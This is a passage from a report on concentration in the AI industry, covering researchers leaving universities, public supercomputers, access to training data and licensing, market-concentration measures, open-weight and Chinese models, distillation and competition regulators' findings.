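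So universities are not running out of young AI researchers, even if companies still hire twice as many. It is unclear whether the new recruits will stay. Akcigit and colleagues found that moves from universities to companies sped up after 2017 and that young researchers made most of them, although their data end before the recent change. A headcount also ignores differences between researchers, so it rises when a department loses its best-known professor and hires two new graduates. Fortune (2025) interviewed engineering professors and department heads at four American universities, who disagreed about how serious the problem is.

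Akcigit and colleagues also report that researchers mostly left for "incumbents", which they define as firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. This category is not the same as the leading AI laboratories, since it could include a bank but excludes OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Checking what companies claim

When experts move into companies, fewer people can check the companies' work independently. Suppose a developer announces that a new training method has made its model safer. Anyone with access can test how the finished model behaves, unless the provider's terms forbid it. To find out whether the method made the difference, an outsider would need to train the model twice, once with the method and once without. That takes the training code, the data and, if each training run costs $50 million, $100 million. Outsiders can run the comparison on a much smaller model, but the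 developer can reply that the result does not apply to the large one.

Many academics study models that companies have chosen to release. Google published its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers on BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Open-weight models are very useful for this research, but companies decide which models outsiders can examine closely.

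Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved to industry also published 65 per cent fewer papers a year on average, while their patents increased more than sixfold. Employers' rules may not explain the whole drop, since some researchers may have been tired of writing papers before they left. Testimony about those rules is thin. In *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, Tiku (2026) reports that Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic, said he had received policy papers from former academics whose new employers would not let them publish, but he did not name the companies.

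The prospect of a job at a company may influence researchers who have not taken one. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard, told Tiku that most people on one floor at MIT had some idea of working for Anthropic one day. Hiring also affects the study of concentration itself. Anton Korinek, who wrote *Concentrating Intelligence* with Vipra, joined Anthropic in 2026, on leave from the University of Virginia. Korinek may learn things there that no outsider could, but will be less free to publish them.

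### Public computers

Governments have responded by providing computing power for researchers. Besiroglu and colleagues point to the National AI Research Resource in the United States and the AI Research Resource in Britain. The British scheme includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to one H100. At the end of that year, Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, about 220 times as many. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 similar chips, but researchers in many other sciences also use it.

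A machine of Isambard's size could not keep up with the frontier. A $50 million training run would occupy all of it for more than six months, and a run as large as Grok 4's would take about seven years. But an experiment a hundredth the size of the six-month run would take two days, and studying an existing open-weight model usually needs far less. Public machines of this size could therefore help restore outside scrutiny, but they would do little to reduce the companies' lead in building models. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend using them mainly for work that companies are likely to neglect, such as safety research and explaining how large models reach their answers. They also recommend outside audits and arrangements that let researchers examine closed models under controlled conditions, neither of which requires a university to train its own frontier model.

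Companies also give academics free computing credits, but Marciniak warns that these may steer research towards topics that suit the provider's platform. A university that relies on these credits also depends on the firms whose claims it is supposed to check. Public computing schemes avoid that problem, but they need engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together, and companies want to hire the same people. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* argues that money does more good when spent on building strong institutions than on individual stars. For a public computing centre, that means paying for a permanent engineering team as well as the chips.

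## How training data gathers in companies

Training a frontier model requires data as well as chips and engineers. Developers draw on four kinds of data, some of which are much harder for a newcomer to get than others.

| Kind of data | Example | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | News sites, forums, encyclopedias | Anyone who can copy web pages or download an existing collection, unless the site objects |
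| Licensed archives | A newspaper's back issues | Companies that can agree a price with the owner |
| Records of people using a product | Conversations, corrections, ratings | Mainly the company that runs the product |
| Data made to order | Worked solutions from paid experts or from a model | Anyone who can pay the experts or run a good enough model |

Public web text supplies most of the material for pre-training, and for years it was also the easiest to get. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has copied web pages since 2008 and gives its archive away, so a university and a large cloud company could start from the same text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) note in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that refined versions of the archive made up more than 80 per cent of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama.

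### How websites turn crawlers away

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to name crawlers and specify which pages each may visit. OpenAI's training crawler is called GPTBot and Common Crawl's is called CCBot, so a site can bar both and still admit Google's search crawler. Crawlers can ignore the file, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies from 2025 in which those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied with it. *terms.txt* (2026) notes that Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and manages their traffic, caught the AI search company Perplexity using undeclared crawlers on sites that had barred its official one.

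The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where training data comes from, carried out the first large audit of these files. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined about 14,000 web domains behind three public training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The sample combined the 2,000 domains that contributed the most text to each collection, 3,950 in total after removing overlaps, with 10,000 chosen at random from the 10 million that appear in all three. The researchers used an archive of old web pages to reconstruct each site's rules month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

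In mid-2023, about 1 per cent of the text in the collections came from sites that completely barred at least one AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024, the share was 5 to 7 per cent. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent in a year. An even larger share, 45 per cent of C4, came from sites whose terms of service restricted crawling or AI use, although most crawlers ignore such terms.

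These figures overstate what any one developer lost, because a site counted as restricted if it shut out even one of seven organisations. C4's largest sources barred OpenAI from 25.9 per cent of their text, Anthropic and Common Crawl from 13.3 per cent each, and Meta from 4.1 per cent. An unknown start-up would presumably have lost almost nothing. Blocking by name therefore worked against the best-known companies, as Longpre and colleagues point out.

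Some publishers have since switched from blocking named crawlers to blocking all except those they approve. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reports that the Journal's publisher, Dow Jones, has done this since May 2026. The Journal's approved list has more than 60 names, including search engines and three OpenAI crawlers. An unknown start-up must now negotiate to get access. Only about 2 per cent of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites use this method so far. In October 2026, according to CNA's *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (2026), AI companies also promised to honour a single standard instruction in place of a separate one for each crawler. That would make it easier for publishers to refuse, but little-known companies would no longer avoid being blocked because publishers hadn't heard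 of them.

Search companies are harder to refuse, because a site that leaves the search results loses visitors. Sites barred Google's search crawler from just 1 per cent of the text in C4's largest sources. If one crawler gathers pages for both search and training, a small site may have to accept the training to keep its visitors. Cloudflare planned to block Google's crawler on sites that refuse AI training, but dropped the plan in September 2026, according to *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026). Cloudflare now turns such refusals into a robots.txt rule, which Microsoft plans to honour in Bing from early 2027.

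Non-profit users can lose access by accident. A publisher that wants to stop commercial training often bars archives and research crawlers too, because robots.txt cannot distinguish crawlers by purpose. When a newspaper bars Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, universities that rely on Common Crawl stop geting the newspaper's new articles, while a company with a licence still gets them.

### Why later counts disagree

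In later surveys, the share of sites refusing crawlers ranged from under 1 per cent to more than half, depending on which sites they covered. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites in September 2025 and found that 10.6 per cent barred GPTBot. The share was 25 per cent among the top thousand and 34 per cent in a separate sample of 3,668 news outlets. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that about three-quarters of the publishers it studied had barred an OpenAI crawler at some point.

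Few ordinary websites opt out of AI training. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026 and found that between 0.70 per cent (Germany) and 3.82 per cent (the Czech Republic) had opted out. Many of these sites' owners may not have chosen to do so, because default settings of web platforms and hosting companies produced 78 per cent of the Czech opt-outs. The figures are also slightly too low because Lawenda took the sites from Common Crawl's own lists, which omit sites that bar its crawler. A random sample from the Slovak registry showed that such lists miss about a third of opt-outs.

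Small choices of method also affect the figures. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) first reported that 25.2 per cent of the most popular sites barred GPTBot in November 2026. Four days later it cut the figure to 16.8 per cent, because it had counted sites that refused to show their robots.txt file as barring all crawlers. Differences between surveys are therefore not reliable evidence of a trend. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, which use one method throughout, blocking of AI crawlers rose steadily from 2023 to 2025, while blocking of Google's search crawler stayed level.

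Reliable news outlets are also more likely to block AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55 per cent of news outlets rated highly for factual reporting barred GPTBot, against 4 per cent of those with a low rating. In FineWeb, a cleaned-up English version of Common Crawl, the share of text from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46 per cent in 2020 to 0.26 per cent in 2025. However, the share of FineWeb that an automatic scorer judged educational rose from 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent since.

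### When public text might run out

Stanford HAI cites a projection by Epoch AI that developers could use up the stock of human-written public text between 2026 and 2032. At that point, the largest training runs would need all of that text, and developers would have to find other data for larger runs.

The range is only six years wide because training sets grow so fast. If the usable stock is 300 trillion tokens, and the largest training set starts at 30 trillion and doubles every year, it reaches the limit in a little over three years. A stock ten times larger would add only about three more years. Some leading researchers already consider the supply exhausted. New text is also less useful than it looks. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that machines have written more than half of newly published online content since January 2025.

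A shortage of new public text would not necessarily help the largest companies. Once every developer has the same public text, spending more on collecting it gives no advantage, and companies that were behind can catch up in that kind of data. But developers would then compete over private data, where money and an existing product matter more.

### What a licence costs

OpenAI's licensing deal with News Corp, the owner of Dow Jones, is worth more than $250 million, according to Deck. That is well above MiniMax's whole budget for research compute, although the licence figure covers training and other uses of the articles together. Amazon licensed the New York Times's content for training in May 2025, and by the middle of that year Meta was reportedly in talks with other news organisations.

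A lump-sum licence is a fixed cost, so it favours large providers, just as the cost of pre-training does. A $250 million licence works out at 50 cents per user for a provider with 500 million users, and $25 per user for one with 10 million. Publishers could avoid this by charging according to use, so that a small company pays a small fee.

Some publishers already let only the company that pays them crawl their sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Washington Post and Le Monde, among others, allow OpenAI's crawlers but block those of its rivals. This does not prove that their contracts with OpenAI are exclusive, and a rival with enough money might get the same terms.

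A single archive adds little to the volume of a large model's training data. A newspaper that published 100,000 articles a year for 50 years, at 1,000 tokens each, would have 5 billion tokens, or about one six-thousandth of a 30-trillion-token training set. Developers would hardly miss that much ordinary text. They pay publishers for accuracy, fresh news and protection from lawsuits.

### What the courts have changed

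Lawsuits have put a price on taking data without permission. In July 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement in which Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for using some 482,000 pirated books, or about $3,000 per book (AP, 2026). Anthropic can afford the settlement, which is little more than 1 per cent of what the company had on hand when it filed to sell shares, but few start-ups could survive a bill that large.

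However, an earlier ruling in the same case suggests that a newcomer could acquire training data much more cheaply by buying books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that training on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites. At $20 a copy, 482,000 books would cost less than $10 million, plus the cost of scanning them.

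Other courts may not agree. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that Alsup's ruling and one on Meta in the same month each depended on the facts of the case. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on whether AI training can be "fair use", the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. It ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had built a legal search tool with material derived from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in generative AI cases to test its reasoning almost immediately.

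The question was still open in the United States in November 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). This uncertainty suits companies that can afford lawyers and settlements. European law is clearer. As Lawenda explains, developers may mine content they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has opted out in a machine-readable way, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect the opt-out.

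### The data flywheel

A popular product generates records that newcomers cannot scrape or easily buy. Suppose a programmer asks an assistant for some code, finds that it fails, pastes in the error message and accepts the second attempt. The provider now has a real task, a bad answer and a better one. If its terms allow, it can remove personal details, pick out the most informative records and use them in post-training to reward answers like the second. A model that solves more of these tasks attracts more programmers, who leave more records. Business writers call this loop a data flywheel.

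The records are valuable partly because much of the web text in training collections does not match the tasks people use conversational AI for, as Longpre and colleagues found when they compared the two.

Still, each extra record helps less as a company gathers more. If a developer asks users which of two answer styles they prefer, 10,000 votes give the result to within about 1 percentage point. A hundred times as many votes narrow that margin only tenfold. Scale helps more with unusual requests. A task that comes up once in 10 million conversations will appear about 100 times in a billion, but a small provider with a million conversations will probably never see it. So the feedback loop between users and data should be strongest in rare and specialised work.

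There is little public evidence of how large the flywheel effect is. A good test would be to train the same model with and without users' records, then measure how many customers the better version gained. Only providers have the data to do this. The indirect evidence suggests that the flywheel does not keep newcomers out, since xAI caught up without years of conversations with its own assistant. But a modest advantage could still matter between companies whose models are otherwise about equal.

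### What synthetic data can and cannot replace

A company without users or archives can pay people to create data. Longpre and colleagues paid their annotators $25 to $30 an hour to label websites, a rate they describe as well above the industry standard. At $30 an hour, 100,000 hours of work would cost $3 million. Doctors or senior engineers would cost several times as much, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of compute.

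Synthetic data, which models generate, costs less per example but works better at some stages of training than at others. For pre-training, Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that it can fully make up for a shortage of real text. Mixing synthetic and real text can speed up training, sometimes five to ten times, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real data alone. Training only on synthetic data has shown promise for small models and narrow tasks, but this has not carried over to large general-purpose models.

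One reason is that rare material gets lost. If one document in 10,000 mentions a certain fact and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly, there is a 37 per cent chance that 10,000 documents generated by the model will all omit the fact. If they do, a new model trained only on those documents cannot learn it. Repeating the process loses more each time. Keeping real text in the training data can prevent the collapse.

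Synthetic data does better in post-training, where Stanford HAI reports gains in following instructions, handling long documents and reasoning. In mathematics and programming, a developer can have a model attempt a problem many times, check the answers automatically and keep only the correct ones. The check adds information the model did not reliably have. No program can check in the same way whether an essay is wise or a news report is true, and a model can't work out yesterday's events from old data. A newcomer also needs a capable model to start with, though it may be able to use an open-weight model or distillation.

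### A small model with well-chosen data

Stanford HAI's example of careful data selection is the Allen Institute's OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, against an estimated 3 trillion for Grok 4. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, Stanford HAI's chart shows 78.1 per cent for OLMo 3 and 92.7 per cent for Grok 4, which means that OLMo 3 got three times as many answers wrong. Stanford HAI therefore overstates the similarity when it includes AIME 2025 among the benchmarks on which it calls the two models comparable.

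Even so, a non-profit without a mass-market chatbot came within 15 points of one of the most expensive models ever trained on a mathematics test. It removed duplicates, selected text for quality and tested different mixtures, and it used far fewer tokens than the leading models. Stanford HAI's summary attributes the result to this curation alone, but its fuller account also mentions a training programme that changed from stage to stage, so the data may not fully explain the result. A mathematics test is also weak evidence of knowledge of current events or specialised trades, where private records should help most.

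Other developers can learn from such work only if they can see the data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examines downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. The share of downloads that were of models whose developers disclosed the training data fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025.

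## How concentrated the market is, and what pulls against it

If chips, experts and data are all concentrated in large companies, a few firms should end up with most of the market for models. Published measurements disagree about whether this has happened. One puts the market well below the level that US competition agencies consider highly concentrated, and another puts it well above, largely because they cover different customers.

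### One number for a whole market

The usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. In the example that is about 3.3, which is less than four because squaring gives the largest firm extra weight.

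US agencies treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and use the index mainly to judge mergers. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, their joint share of 30 per cent would contribute 900 to the index instead of 500, raising it to 3,400.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each stage of the AI supply chain, from refined metals to finished models. Use of frontier models scored about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, both under the threshold. The physical inputs scored far higher. Only three firms make the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and that stage scored 4,174. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, does about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working AI chip, so packaging scored 8,100. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print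 the finest circuits, so that stage scored 10,000. Akimitsu concludes that public debate about competition in AI focuses on the least concentrated part of the industry.

The main danger from these suppliers is that deliveries might stop, because many of the inputs are a small part of a chip's cost. Gallium, a metal that chipmakers use, is an extreme case. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's supply and banned exports to the United States in 2024. If gallium made up 0.1 per cent of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would raise that cost by less than 1 per cent, but without gallium the factory could not make the chip. A stoppage would hurt every AI developer, though probably those that already own or rent the most chips would suffer least. It would not give TSMC or ASML any say over what a chatbot tells its users, so the score for models matters more for that question.

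### Whose use counts

Akimitsu's figure of 1,150 comes from a snapshot of OpenRouter taken on 20 July 2026. OpenRouter is a marketplace that lets software reach hundreds of models through a single API. It served more than 5 million developers by late 2025, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025). In the snapshot, the largest firm had 19 per cent of the tokens and every other firm had less than 16 per cent.

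OpenRouter's figures are a rather poor proxy for the whole market, though Akimitsu calls them one. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) points out that they leave out developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, chat apps and models that companies run on their own machines. A bank that has a contract with OpenAI, for example, has little reason to go through OpenRouter. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter data in their study of open-weight models but decided against it, partly because the figures favour models that have no API elsewhere.

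The figure also covers many models that are not at the frontier. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that the five most-used models on OpenRouter in the same week of July were all Chinese open-weight models, and that developers were choosing them because they were cheap. An index of frontier models alone would include fewer firms and would almost certainly be higher.

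Counting tokens instead of money makes cheap models look more important too. Suppose one model handles 90 per cent of a platform's tokens at 10 cents per million, and another handles the remaining 10 per cent at $5 per million. The expensive model takes 85 per cent of the money. Something similar happens on OpenRouter. In the week to 22 November 2026, the six Chinese models among the top nine handled nearly six times as many tokens as the three American ones. Yet Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 per cent of spending on implementing software, the platform's largest spending category, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site. The best-placed Chinese model took 10.1 per cent.

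The July figure is also out of date. In that November week, two DeepSeek models handled 38 per cent of all tokens on OpenRouter. DeepSeek's share alone adds about 1,470 to the index, more than the July figure for the whole market. A single firm with 42.4 per cent would take the index past 1,800, whatever the other firms' shares.

### Where the 88 per cent comes from

Three providers account for 88 per cent of American companies' use of models through APIs, according to a much-repeated figure. If they had equal shares of 29.3 per cent, they would together add about 2,580 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Any unequal split would make their contribution higher.

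The high figure comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. For *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) asked 495 American decision-makers in November 2025 what share of their AI work used each model. They weighted the answers by the scale of each company's use and compared the results with published finances. They estimated that Anthropic had 40 per cent of spending, OpenAI 27 and Google 21, which puts the index at 2,770 or slightly more. The report discloses that Menlo has invested in both Anthropic, which has the largest share in this estimate, and OpenRouter, the source of the low figure.

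A survey for a rival investor, Andreessen Horowitz, found a different market leader. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed executives at 100 large companies and put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56 per cent. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI. That share alone adds more than 3,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures concentration by summing the squares of firms' market shares.

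Each investor found the company it had invested in to be in the lead, but neither necessarily distorted the numbers. Wang and colleagues surveyed only large companies, in several regions, and excluded AI coding start-ups, while Anthropic is especially strong in coding. The respondents were not a random sample either. Both surveys put the market far above 1,800, which is somewhat reassuring because the investors backed rival companies. But both investors would benefit if people believed that a few leaders will keep the market.

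| Market | Basis | HHI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | Number of models | About 490 | Akimitsu |
| Frontier models released in 2025, by country | Number of models | At least 4,000 | Calculated from Akimitsu |
| OpenRouter, July 2026 | Tokens | About 1,150 | Akimitsu |
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | Tokens | At least 1,470 | Calculated from Yicai Global |
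| American companies' API use, November 2025 | Estimated spending | At least 2,770 | Calculated from Tully and colleagues |
| Large companies in several regions, January 2026 | Spending | At least 3,100 | Calculated from Wang and colleagues |

An investigator should draw the market around the products a buyer would accept as substitutes. Someone who needs to sort emails can choose among dozens of models, so the low concentration figures describe that person's position fairly well. A company that wants the best coding assistant has perhaps three serious choices. The critics' argument is mainly about frontier models, and the spending surveys are the better guide to those, despite their sponsors.

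Even when the index is high, the leaders can lose customers quickly, which gives them less power over those customers than their market shares suggest. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI had 50 per cent of American companies' spending in 2023, Anthropic 12 and Google 7, which gives an index of at least 2,690. Two years later the index was almost the same, but OpenAI had lost nearly half its share and Anthropic's had more than tripled. In between, Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) put the leader's share at 32 per cent. Wang and colleagues found that 81 per cent of large companies were using or testing models from at least three families, up from 68 per cent less than a year before.

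### Falling prices

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 today will cost about 8 cents in a year and 0.6 cents in two. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell much faster than the general rate, dropping 750-fold from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

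Falling prices make customers whose needs stay the same less dependent on any one provider. If last year's best model was good enough for a hospital's appointment letters, many suppliers can probably offer an equivalent this year at a very low price. Some users also leave when a price rises. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化* reports that use of MiniMax's M3.1 Flash on OpenRouter fell by about 55 per cent after its free trial ended, compared with the trial's last week.

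But prices can fall without much competition, because even a monopolist benefits from better chips and more efficient models. Many customers also want better performance than last year's models offered. Tully and colleagues observe that programmers are fairly insensitive to price and will pay more for better performance, and Wang and colleagues found that 75 per cent of Anthropic's customers were using at least one of its two most advanced models. These customers care about the price of frontier models, which Epoch AI's estimate does not measure. The cost of training a frontier model has meanwhile risen, so entering the market can be expensive even when using a model is cheap.

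### How much open-weight models compete

In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the leading closed models by some months. This lag limits how long a frontier developer can charge more for having a better model. If the lag were six months, a company that spent $1 billion on a new model would have about half a year to earn it back before customers could download an equally good one and pay only to run it.

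Downloads show who supplies the open-weight models that people try. Longpre and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day for each model. For most comparisons, they excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody then uses.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent of model downloads. Their share then fell sharply as independent developers and online communities adapted image generators and other models. In 2025 the market began to concentrate again, this time around Chinese companies. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads and American developers 15.8 per cent. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen had 14 per cent between them.

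The remaining downloads are more concentrated than they look. Three groups that repackage other people's models, often by storing the weights less precisely so that they fit on ordinary machines, accounted for more than 22 per cent. These groups make models easier to run, but they still depend on others to train the originals.

Most of these downloads don't compete with frontier models either. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model, and only about a fifth of downloads were of text-generating models. Downloads are also a weak measure of use, since one copy may serve a million people or go unused.

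American companies were slow to adopt open-weight models at first. Tully and colleagues found that open-weight models fell from 19 per cent to 11 per cent of companies' use during 2025, with Chinese ones at about 1 per cent. The market may have changed soon after the survey. In late November 2025, only one of the nine most-used models on OpenRouter was Chinese, and a year later six were. In July 2026 Axios described companies moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones.

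A report by the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives describes the same shift. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), its examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs found that both start-ups and large companies were choosing Chinese models because they were cheap and easy to customise and worked well. The chairs had political reasons to stress the danger, but their explanation of the appeal agrees with what Axios reported. Neither source gives a market share, so we can't tell from them how far the 11 per cent has risen.

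### Catching up by copying

Distillation helps followers stay close to the leaders. A follower sends a stronger model many questions through its API, keeps the useful answers, and uses them in post-training. This costs far less than original research. If the 13 million exchanges that MiniMax allegedly drew from Claude averaged 2,000 tokens at $10 per million, they would have cost about $260,000, or roughly 0.2 per cent of MiniMax's budget for research compute.

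In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

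People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A leading company can make distillation harder by limiting how many requests each customer makes, checking who its customers are, hiding the steps of its model's reasoning, or keeping its best model to itself. Such measures could lengthen the Chinese lag considerably if the official is right, but they would have much less effect if the developers rely mostly on their own research.

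Distillation could also weaken competition among the leading companies. A company that expects rivals to copy its model within months has less reason to spend billions on the next one, and more reason to control who uses its models. Restrictions meant to stop competitors would also affect researchers and start-ups.

### Dispersing power or moving it abroad

A company that replaces an American model with a Chinese one may only have exchanged one supplier for another. The market is very concentrated by country. In July 2026 Chinese developers had about 66 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter and American developers 33 per cent, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of more than 5,400. Akimitsu found a similar pattern in model development, with Chinese organisations releasing 79 of the 164 frontier models in the 2025 sample and American organisations 68.

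The House chairs see this as a security risk. They warned that American companies would need years to remove Chinese models later, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the United States to build up its own open models, which suggests they object more to the Chinese models' origin than to their openness.

How much a user depends on China varies with how they run the model. Someone who uses DeepSeek's own API relies on the company for every answer and shares every request with it. Someone who runs the downloaded weights on machines in Frankfurt avoids both, but still depends on Chinese companies for the next version and gets whatever behavior post-training has left in the model. A Chinese developer or its government could also decide to keep future models closed.

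Open-weight models give more people control over running a model, even when the models come from only two countries, but they do much less to spread the ability to make one. A European business still benefits from having suppliers in two countries rather than one, since American and Chinese suppliers are unlikely to impose the same terms. An American business that switches to a Chinese model gives up a domestic supplier, subject to American courts and regulators, for a cheaper foreign one. Users must still rent or buy chips, whoever made the model, and the large cloud companies own most of those chips.

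### What competition authorities found

Competition authorities have looked closely at the ties between model developers and cloud companies. In *AI Foundation Models* (2023), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that the market could stay competitive if developers kept access to data and computing power and customers could switch. It was more worried by April 2024, when an update described more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The authority warned that these companies could restrict access to inputs, use their position in other markets to steer customers, and use partnerships to strengthen both advantages.

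The CMA then examined several deals individually and blocked none of them. In September 2024 it decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger, so such deals do not always escape review, but it found no serious harm to competition. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained enough control for a merger investigation. These decisions concerned whether the law applied to a particular deal, not the combined effect of many deals, which was the subject of the 2024 warning.

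In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which draws on internal company documents to examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The investors received shares in revenue or ownership and some rights to be consulted. The developers agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. Some investors also gained access to sensitive information about their partner's models and business. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and for rivals to obtain chips and engineers, but did not find that anyone had broken the law.

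Some of those ties have since loosened because OpenAI and Anthropic each rent computing power from several cloud companies. This gives each laboratory more bargaining power, but a start-up without their revenue would find it hard to do the same.

Regulators have since targeted the cloud companies more directly. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the FTC had opened a broad investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud and AI businesses. A year later the European Commission began examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on very large platforms. Akimitsu thinks authorities can usefully intervene in clouds and models but can do little about lithography or gallium, where the only supplier may be a foreign company or state.

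### Four ways the market could go

Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, argues that nobody can yet know what the AI market will look like, and that governments should plan for several outcomes. Gahntz, who works for the Economic Democracy Fund and Mozilla and wants less concentration, builds four scenarios based on whether models will become interchangeable and whether building a competitive one will take huge amounts of capital. The table's last column adds the kind of evidence that would point to each scenario.

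| Scenario | Interchangeable models? | Huge capital needed? | Who gains most, besides chip and compute suppliers | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | No | Makers and distributors of applications | Developers with modest budgets match each new frontier model within weeks |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | Yes | Owners of infrastructure, with some room for applications | Prices converge while the number of frontier developers falls |
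| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general tasks | No | Companies with valuable data about one industry | Models trained on private industry data keep beating newer general models |
| Big AI | No | Yes | Frontier laboratories and the largest technology companies | The open-weight lag grows and customers keep paying extra for the best model |

Chip and compute suppliers do well in all four scenarios, so cheap and plentiful models would not remove every source of concentration. Gahntz thinks only Big AI, the scenario critics fear most, would justify the frontier laboratories' very high valuations, so investors are betting on that scenario.

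Current evidence suggests that the market differs by type of work. Routine tasks look close to Generic AI or Brent Crude AI, since developers on OpenRouter have moved very large volumes of usage to cheap models within a year. Demanding programming looks more like Big AI, because customers pay a premium for the strongest models and only a few companies can afford to build them. It is less clear which scenario the cost of following the leaders supports, since MiniMax and Z.ai spent far less than OpenAI but still more than most universities or start-ups could raise.

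The most useful thing to track is probably how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and why that lag changes. If it shrank because followers found cheaper ways to train, that would be strong evidence against lasting control by a few firms. It would be weaker evidence if the lag shrank through distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, because the leading companies could widen the lag again by restricting access to their models.

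## How users come to depend on a provider, and how access can end

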